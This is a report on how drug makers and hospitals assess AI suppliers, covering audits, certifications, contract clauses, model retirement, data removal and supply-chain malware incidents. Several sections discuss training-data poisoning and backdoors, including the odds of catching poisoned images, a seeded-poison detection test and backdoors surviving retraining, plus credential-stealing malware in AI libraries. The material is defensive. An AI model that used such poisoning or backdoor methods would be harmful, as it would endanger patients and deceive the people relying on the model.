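The customer first classifies the product by the harm a wrong output could cause, because the class determines how much evidence the customer needs. A model that inspects vials without human review belongs in a high class, because it can let a cracked vial reach a patient. A tool that summarises batch records can go in a lower class as long as the reviewer also reads the records.

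The customer then sends a questionnaire and asks for documents such as security policies, test reports, the component list and any certificates. Comparing the answers and documents often reveals more than reading each one alone. If the supplier answers that every label change leaves an audit trail, but its data-flow diagram shows a contractor labelling images in a spreadsheet, the customer can ask about the discrepancy in the audit.

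The audit tests whether the supplier follows its own procedures. At the vial supplier, the auditor could start from the installed version 3.2 and work backwards. The supplier would produce the image snapshot that version was built from, and the auditor would recalculate its hash. Together they would check who made and who approved each of 25 label changes. The auditor could also ask a labeller to try deleting an image, which the system should refuse.

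A random sample of 25 records is a reasonably good way to find a neglected procedure but a poor way to find poisoned training data. If 5% of label changes lack the required second approval, a sample of 25 changes has a 72% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker mislabelled 50 of 20,000 images, the chance that a sample of 25 images would include at least one is only about 6%.

After the audit, the customer approves the supplier, rejects it or approves it with conditions. A conditional approval might let the plant use the vial model as long as people reinspect some of the accepted vials until the supplier has introduced a second approval for labels. The quality unit records the decision and the reasons for it so that inspectors can review them. It then repeats the assessment at a set interval, perhaps every year for a high-risk product, and sooner if the supplier has a security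 incident or changes its labelling contractor or cloud host.

### The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council published a detailed version of this process in its April 2026 guide. The lead authors were Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells software for managing supplier risk, and Samantha Jacques of the hospital group McLaren Health. Most of the other contributors came from hospitals, insurers, device makers and consultancies. The guide follows a product through seven phases:

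- **Phase 0:** decide whether the problem needs AI at all, and classify the risk.
- **Phase 1:** evaluate the supplier.
- **Phase 2:** negotiate the contract.
- **Phase 3:** test and install the product, and train its users.
- **Phase 4:** monitor its performance and security.
- **Phase 5:** respond to incidents.
- **Phase 6:** retire or replace it.

The Phase 0 classification has four impact levels. The guide's examples come from hospitals, and the last column below applies the same levels to a drug maker's products.

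| Impact level | Role of the AI | Example in the guide | Drug maker's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Failure would not affect care, safety or significant sums of money | E-mail autocomplete | Tool that schedules meetings |
| Medium | People review all outputs and make the decisions | Tool that suggests billing codes | Summaries of batch records |
| High | Substantially influences important decisions | Automated dosing recommendations | Ratings that determine which deviations the plant investigates |
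| Critical | Acts with little or no human control where lives are at risk | Insulin pump | Vial inspection |

In Phase 1, the hospital checks what it would check for any supplier, including finances, insurance, certificates and references. It then examines AI-specific matters such as the origin of the training data, protection against attacks on the model, and the supplier's own suppliers. The phase ends with a risk rating, a list of unmet requirements and a recommendation.

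The council wants hospitals to assess products they already own as well. Many hospitals discovered through inventories that firmware updates or new features in their patient-record systems had added AI without triggering a review. A drug plant's change control should catch such an update, but only if the supplier mentions the AI in its release notes.

Appendix G contains 101 questions: seven on whether the organisation needs the product, 25 for any supplier and 69 specific to AI. The security questions in the last group include:

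- What controls prevent data poisoning or adversarial inputs?
- What controls prevent model theft or reverse engineering?
- How does the supplier mitigate prompt injection?
- What monitoring exists for abnormal behaviour of the AI?
- Which outside models, interfaces or data services does the product use?
- How does the supplier control model versions and return to an earlier one?

The questions come without model answers, and they have gaps. Phase 1 includes protection against membership inference and model inversion, but none of the 69 AI questions mentions either attack. The poisoning question has three follow-up prompts, on input validation, adversarial attacks and monitoring unusual inputs, but none expressly mentions training data. A supplier could therefore answer all three by describing only the running product.

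The guide is written mainly for organisations that care for patients. Many of its questions concern HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and it excludes research-only AI that touches neither production systems nor patient data. A company buying a model to design molecules would therefore have to adapt the guide heavily.

A manufacturer also needs questions about its own good-practice duties. Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2025), in *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, name unclear responsibilities between suppliers and customers as one of the problems that led ISPE to write its AI guide. Besides supplier assessment, that guide covers the quality unit's role and how to investigate incidents and correct their causes. For the vial model, a drug maker could add these questions:

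- Who could see the test images before the supplier froze the weights, and which log shows this?
- How does the supplier record departures from its own procedures, and how does it correct the causes?
- Can staff at the plant open the validation documents and explain them to an inspector?
- May a medicines inspector read the customer's audit report?
- Does the supplier announce model changes early enough for the plant to assess them?

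A supplier that mainly sells to hospitals may never have had to answer the first and fourth of these.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire

Each customer sends its own version of the council's questions, and the supplier answers each one. A supplier can instead complete a standard questionnaire once and publish the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, designed its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) for this. The questionnaire pairs each control with a question, such as whether the company reviews its audit policies every year, and has a section for justifying the answer with evidence.

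The questions follow the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 18 domains and applies to any industry. The matrix does not replace the council's questions on clinical validation or patient data, but it divides the work more clearly because the alliance publishes separate guidance for different companies in the supply chain. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. It also lists evidence that a model's developer should keep, so the vial customer can ask by name for items such as the training datasets, security settings and records that link each model version to its data.

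The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry lists suppliers at different levels of assurance, which a hurried buyer could confuse. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 1 as a self-assessment without an outside audit. A Level 1 supplier can also earn a "Valid-AI-ted" badge if software checks its answers. The software can detect vague or missing answers, but it cannot check a complete answer against the supplier's actual practices. Level 2 requires an independent assessment that builds on a SOC 2 report or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001.

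Even at Level 2, the customer still needs to check the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises customers to get the audit report or certificate and look for gaps that matter for their own use. For the vial model, there would be such a gap if the audit covered the supplier's cloud service but not the computers it uses to train models.

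### One question, three answers

Suppose the drug maker asks the vial supplier, "What controls prevent data poisoning?"

The supplier might reply that it follows industry best practice and protects all training data with encryption and strict access controls. This may well be true, but the customer has no way to check it, and any other supplier could give the same reply. Neither measure stops a labeller who is allowed to change labels from mislabelling data.

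A better answer describes a procedure and includes records. The supplier explains that a second person approves every batch of labels and that independent reviewers recheck a random 5% of the images. It attaches the written procedure and last quarter's review log, which shows 14 disagreements and the final label in each case. The customer can look for contradictions, and an auditor can compare the extract with the full log. The disagreements make the answer more believable, since finding none in thousands of images would suggest that the reviewers weren't really looking. But the customer still doesn't know how much poisoned data the procedure would catch.

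The strongest answer gives a result that the customer can check. For example, a drug maker photographs vials on its own line and secretly tampers with 50 of the images, adding a small mark to some and wrong labels to others. It mixes them into a larger set of clean images and sends the set to the supplier, which runs its usual checks on a separate copy of the pipeline so that none of the images can reach a product. The supplier returns a list of suspicious images, and the drug maker compares it with its own record to calculate the detection and false-alarm rates.

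Even if the supplier finds all 50, its checks could still miss up to about 6% of similar poison, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the kinds of tampering the drug maker tried, and an insider who knows the checks could choose another kind. The test is a lot of work for both companies, so it makes sense only for a few critical products. For the rest, the customer can reject the first kind of answer and insist on the second.

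### SOC 2 and the ISO certificates

SOC 2 is a report, although suppliers often call it a certificate. The supplier describes a system and its controls, and an independent accounting firm examines them against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. They might pick 25 people who left the company and check that the supplier closed their accounts on time. The report lists the tests and any failures, and customers normally receive it under a confidentiality agreement.

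The SOC 2 criteria don't mention attacks on models, so a report covers poisoning only if the supplier has described a control against it. A supplier could leave its training servers out of the system description and still receive a clean report covering its customer portal. Customers should therefore read the system description before the auditors' opinion. They should also look for "carved-out" sub-suppliers, whose controls the auditors did not test, and for controls that the supplier expects customers to operate.

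ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. An outside certification body checks how a company assesses its risks, chooses controls and corrects failures. Its auditors first review the company's documents, then use interviews and samples to check what happens in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year, and covers only the sites and activities in its stated scope. A separate document, the statement of applicability, explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls the company uses. Several controls, such as access control and logging, help protect a training pipeline, but none is specific to machine learning. A company that has never considered data poisoning could still get the certificate.

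ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI, and its certificate also normally lasts three years. The standard covers much more than security, including the effects of AI on people and society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the certificate demonstrates that a management system exists. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, linked only 12 of its own 44 AI security requirements to the standard, and screening training data was not one of the 12. HITRUST has an interest in this comparison because it sells a more detailed certificate, but the standard does let the company choose which attacks to test. An auditor could therefore confirm that a supplier had assessed the risk of membership inference even if nobody had tried the attack.

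### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST's certificate is the only one of the four with a detailed list of security requirements for AI. The list depends on what type of model the product uses, whether the supplier used confidential data to train or inform it, and whether the model itself is secret. The number of requirements ranges from 27 for a rule-based system to 44 for a generative one. The vial model is a predictive model with secret weights, trained on customers' confidential images, so it would have to meet 40.

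An outside assessor tests the controls by examining documents, system settings and samples of records. HITRUST then reviews a sample of the assessor's work and decides whether to issue the certificate. Its guidelines recommend that the assessment team have experience with AI systems, but allow a team without it to document how it compensated, for example through training. A customer should therefore ask who did the assessment.

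The requirements cover 13 threats, including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, model inversion and prompt injection. They omit membership inference and cover model theft only for predictive and rule-based models, so the buyer of a clinical language model should ask about model theft separately.

To guard against poisoning, HITRUST requires the supplier to check training data for suspicious values or patterns before using them, and to remove any it finds. The assessor confirms that the supplier does this, but HITRUST sets no minimum detection rate, so a supplier could pass even with the screening method that missed every poisoned photograph in one of Tamang's tests. HITRUST also requires security tests that consider AI-specific attacks, at least once a year and before each new model goes live, but sets no pass mark for the model.

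The supplier can earn the certificate without meeting every requirement, because HITRUST awards it on the average score. That average must reach 83 out of 100 when the supplier combines the AI assessment with e1 or i1, the two simpler general assessments. By that rule alone, the vial supplier could score zero on six of its 40 requirements, including data screening, and pass with an average of 85 if it got full marks on the others. It would probably have to submit a plan to correct the failures. With r2, the most thorough general assessment, the pass mark is 62, but the scoring is stricter because it also covers written policies and procedures.

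A supplier that fails to earn HITRUST certification still receives a report, marked "validated only". Customers should check for these words, because the report comes from the same assessment as a certificate, and a salesperson could truthfully say that HITRUST issued it.

The certificate lasts one year with e1 or i1 and two years with r2, which includes a check on a sample of the AI requirements after the first year. HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* announces that suppliers can now also get the AI certificate on its own. In its earlier specification, HITRUST argued that a meaningful judgment of an AI system's security requires also examining the servers and software it runs on. A customer that receives a standalone certificate should ask how the assessor dealt with those servers and software.

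HITRUST certifies only systems in operation and excludes software that a company has built but not installed. A supplier that runs a model as an online service can therefore qualify, but one that ships the vial model for the drug maker to install might not, even though the drug maker depends just as much on how the supplier trained the model.

The supplier can also reuse its sub-suppliers' assessment results. It can reuse them in part for 21 of the 44 requirements and in full for four, including the screening of training data. This makes sense when a product is built on another company's language model, because only that company can screen the original training data. If the supplier later fine-tunes the model on hospital notes, those notes need screening too.

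The four kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| | Who tests | Period | Scope | AI attacks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Independent accounting firm | Usually 3 to 12 past months | System and controls that the supplier describes | All, unless the supplier describes a relevant control |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | 3 years, with yearly audits | Security management at stated sites and activities | All, unless the supplier's own risk assessment includes them |
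| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Normally 3 years, with yearly audits | Management of AI within a stated scope | No particular attack test required |
| HITRUST AI security | Outside assessor, then HITRUST | 1 or 2 years | A deployed AI system | Membership inference; theft of generative models |

The Cloud Security Alliance notes that HITRUST also offers an AI risk management assessment, which has 51 controls and does not lead to a certificate. When a supplier mentions HITRUST and AI together, the buyer should find out which assessment the supplier means.

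### What suppliers publish

Suppliers usually announce their certificates but share the details only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. HDAI (2026), which sells predictive AI to healthcare organisations, announced in February that its "core information systems" had earned HITRUST's r2 certificate and the additional AI security certificate. This is stronger evidence than a general security certificate, but a hospital would still need the full report to find out which models the assessor examined and how HDAI scored on each requirement.

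Hippocratic AI, which has developed a language model for healthcare, obtained the e1 certificate for its whole platform, according to 24x7. The certificate covers 44 basic security controls, but by itself it is not evidence of protection against poisoning or prompt injection. A buyer could easily confuse these controls with HITRUST's AI list, which also has up to 44 requirements.

Many AI suppliers run their products on another company's servers and pass on that company's certificates. IBM, for example, publishes a letter in which HITRUST certifies IBM's Power Virtual Server cloud service. The letter lists data centres and the companies that manage them. The certificate is valid for two years, provided IBM has no reportable data breach and makes yearly progress on any corrective plans. The letter is useful evidence about the host, but it does not cover how an AI supplier that rents the servers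 labels data or trains models. It also leaves out scope details, so the customer should ask for the HITRUST letter that includes them and for the HITRUST report with results for each control.

Documents aimed at drug companies follow a similar pattern. Stevanato's covers logins and encryption, and Revvity's covers where customers' data are kept but not attack tests. Suppliers have good reasons to keep network diagrams and unpatched weaknesses confidential, because attackers could use them. They have less reason to withhold the number of poisoned images that a screening method found in a test. MELLODDY showed that even competing drug companies can publish the results of attacks on their models.

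### How far to rely on certificates

The main argument for relying on certificates is that they avoid duplicate work. If 300 customers each audited a supplier for two days a year, its staff would spend 600 days a year hosting auditors, most of whom would ask the same questions about passwords and backups. A small supplier could not host that many audits, and some customers, such as rural hospitals, could not send an auditor. An experienced outside assessor may also find more problems than a customer who has never seen a training pipeline.

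There is also an argument for examining a supplier's processes instead of its models, because a test of version 3.2 gives little evidence about version 3.3. A supplier that reliably checks its data and tests each release is likely to handle the next version properly too. HITRUST's requirement to test every new model before it goes live is therefore valuable, even though the assessor will not see most of those models.

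The objection to assessing a supplier's procedures is that a patient depends on one particular model. A supplier can follow every procedure and still release a model with a backdoor, and an assessor who examines only the procedures will not find it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that hospitals that rely only on standard questionnaires and certificates may get products that later perform badly or prove insecure. The supplier also pays for the assessment and chooses much of its scope.

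HITRUST's statistics do not establish whether certification makes AI systems more secure. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* reports a breach-free rate of 99.62% for HITRUST-certified environments, but this rate covers all its certificates and has no comparison group of similar companies without one. A data breach is also different from a poisoned model, which may go unnoticed for months. HITRUST reports that its AI requirements cover more than 97% of known adversarial techniques, but this figure does not measure how often the requirements stop an attack.

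A certificate is enough evidence for the parts of security that AI products share with other software, such as access control, patching and backups, if its scope includes the training systems. The customer can then spend its own audit days on what certificates cover poorly: who can change labels, how well the screening works and whether the test images stayed separate from the training data. For a critical product such as the vial model, I would not accept a certificate in place of that audit.

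Several customers can also share one audit, as the MELLODDY companies did. Customers of the same vial supplier would first have to agree on how to keep each plant's images and defect rates out of the shared report.

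## Contracts, model updates and incident notice

An audit of the vial supplier in March covers only the company's practices up to then. By autumn the supplier may have retrained the model, changed its labelling contractor or moved to another cloud host, and attackers may have found methods that no tester had tried. A contract can require the supplier to report its changes and to provide new evidence with each version.

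The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide contains 17 sample clauses for commercial contracts and others for business associate agreements, which US health privacy law requires between a hospital and a company that handles patient data for it. No law requires these particular terms. The council says they are not legal advice, and many of the figures are in brackets for the parties to negotiate.

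### The sample terms

| Subject | Sample term |
|---|---|
| Training on customer data | None without written consent that specifies the data, purpose, de-identification method and period |
| Ordinary updates | 30 days' notice, with a trial in a test environment; the customer may delay or reject them |
| Security patches | 72 hours |
| Security incidents | Notice within 24 to 48 hours |
| Loss of performance | Notice within 48 hours if it exceeds an agreed limit |
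| Audits | Allowed on 30 days' notice; the supplier corrects problems within 30 days |
| End of life | At least 12 to 18 months' notice |
| End of contract | Return of data within 30 days; certified destruction of the rest, including patient data held in model weights |

Some of the terms conflict. The sample termination clause lets either party end the contract on 90 days' notice, so a supplier could use it to avoid the 12 to 18 months. The sample confidentiality clause allows disclosure only to employees and contractors, but a drug maker must be able to show security assessments to an inspector. The licence clause forbids any attempt to extract the model, which could rule out some of the customer's own attack tests. A customer that uses these clauses should add exceptions for inspectors and agreed security tests.

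The contract also determines who pays when something goes wrong. The sample clause caps the supplier's total liability, except for matters such as data breaches, gross negligence and privacy violations. The guide warns against an inappropriate cap on damages for patient harm, but its sample wording does not list patient harm as an exception. If the cap is $200,000 and a missed crack leads to a $5 million recall, the supplier pays at most 4% of the cost unless an exception applies.

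Liability gives a supplier a reason to be careful, but it is poor evidence that a control works. A supplier can promise 99.5% accuracy without having measured it, and a small company with few assets risks little by accepting unlimited liability. The customer should ask for test results and proof of insurance.

### How fast a supplier must report an incident

The guide's chapter on contracts suggests a deadline of 24 to 48 hours for notice of security incidents, but a sample clause elsewhere in the guide requires notice within two hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others. On a line that fills 300 vials a minute around the clock, the model classifies 36,000 vials in two hours and 864,000 in 48. The plant may have to hold back or reinspect every vial classified before the supplier gives notice.

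Notice periods add up along the supply chain. If a cloud host has 48 hours to notify the supplier of an incident, and the supplier has another 48 to notify the drug maker, the drug maker could fill 1.7 million vials before learning of it.

In the sample agreement for patient data, the two-day deadline starts when the supplier discovers the incident. Abtahi and colleagues estimated that poisoning can go unnoticed for months, so a short deadline is of little use unless the contract also requires the supplier to look for tampering, for example by rechecking labels and reviewing access logs.

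The parties should also define what counts as an incident, because a supplier might treat 50 wrong labels as a quality problem and the theft of its weights as a private matter. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's terms cover model failures and performance anomalies, and the version for patient data adds model theft. A drug maker could add unauthorised changes to training images or labels, stolen signing keys, and incidents at sub-suppliers. The supplier can send a short first notice and explain the root cause later, as long as the first notice includes the affected model versions and dates and advice on what the plant should do.

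After a serious incident, the sample terms let the customer keep the system disconnected until it is satisfied with the supplier's explanation and repairs. If attackers may have broken into the supplier's infrastructure, the supplier must also provide an independent penetration test. The customer should ask for a model retrained from a snapshot that predates the break-in, in case the intruders changed the training data.

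### Urgent patches and change control

When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, security staff want to install the patch within hours. But under change control, the plant must assess the patch first, because it could also alter how the system inspects vials.

The guide does not resolve this conflict. In one passage, 72 hours is the notice a supplier gives before a security patch, while in another it is the deadline for delivering an emergency patch. The sample wording also requires release notes covering security updates 30 days before deployment, which, read literally, would make the plant wait a month for an urgent fix.

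A better contract would have the supplier issue security patches separately from model updates, so that the plant can repair its operating system without accepting a retrained model. The plant can also approve a procedure for urgent patches in advance:

1. Quality and security staff assess the flaw on the day they hear of it. If the inspection computer can run without a network, they disconnect it to gain time.
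2. A technician installs the patch on a test computer and confirms that the hash of the model files has not changed.
3. The test computer classifies a fixed set of reference images, and the technician compares every result with the earlier ones.
4. If the results match, the technician patches the production computer and checks that the update has not reset any security settings.
5. The quality unit completes the remaining paperwork within an agreed number of days, and the plant keeps the previous version ready.

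The third step is necessary even if the hash matches, because a patched software library may calculate slightly differently with the same weights.

This procedure does not help if the model itself is poisoned, since the supplier needs time to find the bad data and retrain. Until then, the plant can return to an earlier version or inspect by hand. The guide recommends a shortened revalidation of the earlier version, because conditions may have changed since the plant last used it. For example, a model trained before the plant switched to blue caps may reject good vials.

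### Planned updates to medical devices

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it reviews the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which for the insulin pump might look like this:

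- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the dosing model twice a year on new glucose readings to reduce its prediction error. Staff will release each update, and every pump will receive the same one.
- **Modification protocol.** This part explains how the manufacturer will collect the data, retrain and test the model, and distribute the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
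- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application, but it must document them in its quality system. If a retrained model fails a pass mark, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. The manufacturer can still make minor changes outside the plan if they would not need a new application.

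The FDA recommends that the plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider updates that software installs automatically, or that adapt a device to one patient or hospital, but it regards automatic updates as more complex and suggests setting limits on them. The agency issued final guidance on these plans again in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

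The FDA reviews the method in advance but not the later models. The 2024 guidance recommends that the labelling disclose the plan and explain how users will learn of changes. A hospital could go further and require in its contract the test results for each version. Good test results don't rule out a backdoor, so the contract could also require a record of changes to the training data.

The vial supplier and the drug maker could agree on a similar plan in their contract. It might allow retraining twice a year on new images from the same line, with no change to the reject threshold. The supplier could offer a new version only if it rejected all 60 test vials for each type of critical crack and no more than 1% of good vials. The plant would still have to assess each version under change control, but both companies would know the tests and pass marks in advance.

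### Products built on a hosted language model

The supplier of the batch-record assistant may depend on a language model that another company runs. That company can retire the model on much shorter notice than the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends:

| Company | Usual minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| Supplier, under the council's sample terms | 12 to 18 months |
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
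| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
| Microsoft, as host of OpenAI models (2025 terms) | 60 days |
| DigitalOcean, a cloud host | 14 days |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows how little time this can leave. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. After that date, requests to the model will fail. If the assistant's supplier needs six weeks to adapt and test a replacement, and the drug maker then needs ten weeks to validate it, the change will take 112 days.

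Suppliers can start preparing a replacement before the formal retirement notice, because Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. A cautious supplier would have a validated replacement ready by then.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its deprecations page does not explain the shorter period. A developer on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". A supplier that builds on these models should therefore plan for less than six months' notice.

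Fine-tuned models are especially exposed because OpenAI shuts them down with the base model. On 6 January 2027, it will also stop letting existing customers create self-service fine-tuning jobs. A supplier that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on batch records would lose its model eight days later and could not rebuild it through the same service.

A company between the model maker and the customer can also withdraw a model before the maker does. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming assistant 25 days' notice and set a removal date more than seven months before OpenAI's. Microsoft and DigitalOcean publish their own retirement terms for the models they host, though DigitalOcean may adjust its dates to match the model maker's. The drug maker therefore needs to know who hosts the model as well as who made it.

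**Version pinning** prevents some unannounced changes. The supplier requests a dated version of the model instead of a general name that may later point to a newer one. It should also keep its own instructions, filters and reference documents fixed, since changing any of them can alter the answers. Pinning stops working when the host retires the version, and the replacement may not accept the same settings. With older Claude models, suppliers could make answers more repeatable by lowering the "temperature", which controls randomness in word choice. Claude Opus 5.5, the recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, returns an error if a supplier changes the temperature from its default. The drug maker would then have to revalidate an assistant whose answers might vary more.

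**Flow-down clauses** require the supplier to pass its own duties on to its sub-suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends them for security and privacy, along with a list of all outside AI services and a right for the customer to reject subcontractors. A small labelling company will probably accept such terms, but a model maker with thousands of customers may offer only its standard ones. If a supplier promises 12 months' notice of a model's shutdown but its model maker promises only 60 days, the customer should ask how the supplier will cover the gap. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after shutdown. A supplier could also run an open-weight model on its own servers.

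Anthropic and OpenAI notify their own customers, so the drug maker may hear nothing unless the supplier forwards the message. The contract could require the supplier to do so within two working days.

**An exit plan** explains how the customer will manage if the product disappears. The guide's terms include data in a format that other systems can read, up to 40 hours of help with the move, and tests that compare the old product's outputs with the new one's. These tests have to run before the old model shuts down. For batch records, the simplest fallback is for staff to read the records themselves, if the plant keeps enough trained people. A vial model installed at the plant can keep running if its supplier goes bankrupt, but the licence has to allow this, and there may be nobody left to patch the software.

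### Removing a customer's data from a model

When a contract ends, a supplier can delete the customer's files quite easily, but removing what a model has learned from them is much harder because training spreads each example's influence across many weights.

Suppose the vial supplier trained one model on images from five plants, and one plant leaves and wants its images removed. The surest method is to delete them from the training set, retrain from starting weights that were never trained on them, and destroy the old model, its backups and any models built from it. The other four plants then have to test the new version, but they also need an archived copy of the old one as evidence for inspectors. The contract could allow locked archive copies that nobody may use to inspect new vials or train new models.

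Retraining a small image network is practical, but few suppliers could afford to retrain a large language model from scratch whenever a customer left. Deletion is much simpler if each customer has a separate fine-tuned copy, because the supplier can destroy that copy and its encryption key. Another option is to divide the training data among several smaller models and combine their answers. Then only the models that used the customer's data need retraining, although dividing the data may reduce accuracy.

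Some suppliers may offer "machine unlearning", further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never received the data. This costs less than retraining the model without the data, but it is hard to verify. Backdoors persisted in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that ordinary further training does not reliably remove what a model has learned. The supplier could run membership inference attacks before and after unlearning, but a failed attack does not prove that the data's influence is gone.

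Federated training makes it even harder to withdraw a company's contribution. With secure aggregation, the coordinator never sees any single company's update, so it cannot subtract that update later. A company that joins such a project should assume its contribution will remain in the shared model.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's terms call for destruction under NIST's guidelines 800-88 and a certificate signed by the supplier's chief security officer. The guidelines cover wiping and destroying storage media. A supplier that follows them can make a deleted weight file unrecoverable, but they offer no way to remove one customer's influence from a model that stays in use. The customer should therefore ask exactly what the supplier is certifying:

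| The supplier certifies that it has | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Deleted the customer's files | Deletion logs covering backups and sub-suppliers |
| Destroyed every model trained on them | List of model versions, hashes and known copies |
| Retrained without them | Provenance record for the new model and the list of files used |
| Applied machine unlearning | Method, and attack results before and after |

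A certificate can't prove that nobody kept a copy, but a false one gives the customer grounds for a claim. For patient data, the guide adds that before a supplier can keep a model it says no longer contains such data, an expert or a similar check has to confirm the claim. The best time to agree on these terms is when the customer consents to training, because the customer can still refuse.

### What suppliers object to

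Besides the cost of hosting audits, suppliers worry about auditors seeing another drug maker's images and about the security risk from each visitor with access to the training servers. A supplier also can't let an auditor into a model maker's premises unless its contract with the model maker allows it. These are good reasons to limit routine audits, but they are weaker after a serious incident or for a critical product. The sample clause's 30 days' notice also gives a supplier time to tidy up, so the contract should allow a faster audit after an incident.

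Suppliers have a stronger case against giving customers an unlimited right to delay updates. If a supplier releases four versions a year and customers may stay on any of them, it could be maintaining 12 versions after three years. It might then have to patch and test all 12 for each urgent flaw. On a shared online service, it may be impossible to give each customer a different version.

But a drug maker cannot let a supplier replace the vial model remotely whenever the supplier likes, because the plant would then be using a system it had not assessed. A reasonable compromise is for the supplier to support the current version and the two before it, and for the customer to decide when to switch while its version is still supported. Security patches could have a shorter deadline, and a customer that missed it would accept responsibility for attacks the patch would have prevented.

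Whether a customer gets such terms depends on its bargaining power. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that some suppliers offer one-sided contracts or refuse to sign hospitals' agreements on patient data. A small hospital that cannot get notice of model changes can limit the product to tasks where staff check every output, or decide not to buy it.

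## Incidents and surveys from the field

A contract can require a supplier to tell its customers about an incident, but the supplier seldom has to tell anyone else, so the public record for 2025 and 2026 is incomplete. Most of it concerns ordinary cybercrime, in which attackers stole patient records from companies that sell AI or used AI software to spread malware that steals passwords. No one has reported that attackers changed a model's decisions in any of the cases below.

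### Malware in software libraries

Developers of AI products install much of their code from public collections, such as PyPI for the Python language. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded to PyPI two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models from different companies. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), an earlier attack involving Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws, had exposed the token needed to publish LiteLLM. The malicious versions searched each computer for passwords, keys and sensitive files and sent them to the attackers.

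PyPI blocked the two versions after two hours and 32 minutes, by which time users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The number of victims is smaller, because automated systems may install the same library many times a day. Luck played a large part in the malware's discovery. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, crashing the computers it had infected. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload.

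A supplier could have kept this malware out with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every library a project uses. The installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no such restriction and took the newest version. A rule against installing any library less than three days old would also have worked, though a supplier needs an exception for urgent security fixes. Some suppliers say they "pin" their libraries when they only record version numbers, so a customer should ask whether the list includes hashes.

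Similar attacks followed within weeks. At the end of April, attackers published a malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, which developers use to train deep-learning models. It stole credentials until the maintainers removed it (Paganini, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, 2026). In May, attackers added code to the Python package of the French model maker Mistral AI that downloaded a second program onto Linux computers as soon as the package was loaded (Tom's Hardware, *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have exposed GitHub*, 2026). A wave of malicious packages in June included six for bioinformatics, according to FeedBagel's *PyPI Supply Chain Attacks Expand*. Lock files and a waiting period would have helped against malicious updates to libraries that a supplier already used, but when a package is new to the supplier, someone has to check who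 published it.

The PyTorch Lightning case matters most for a product like the vial model, because the library runs on the computers that hold the training images and the weights. The plant's inspection software doesn't need PyTorch Lightning to classify vials, so a component list based on what the plant has installed could leave the library out. A drug maker that wants to know whether such an attack reached its supplier should also ask for a list of the training libraries.

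### Malicious files in model repositories

In early 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened a remote connection to an attacker when loaded. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the attackers had hidden the code in pickle files. A supplier that rejected pickle files would have avoided the damage.

On 7 May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found a malicious copy of the page for Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model, on Hugging Face under the account name "Open-OSS". *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page included instructions to run a script, which displayed fake training results. A function in the script, named as if it checked the file's integrity, then downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys from Windows computers. The malware was in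 the script, so storing the weights in a safe file format would not have helped.

The page topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the page, 657 had auto-generated names that followed one of two patterns. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six other model pages with nearly the same script, which another account had uploaded two weeks earlier.

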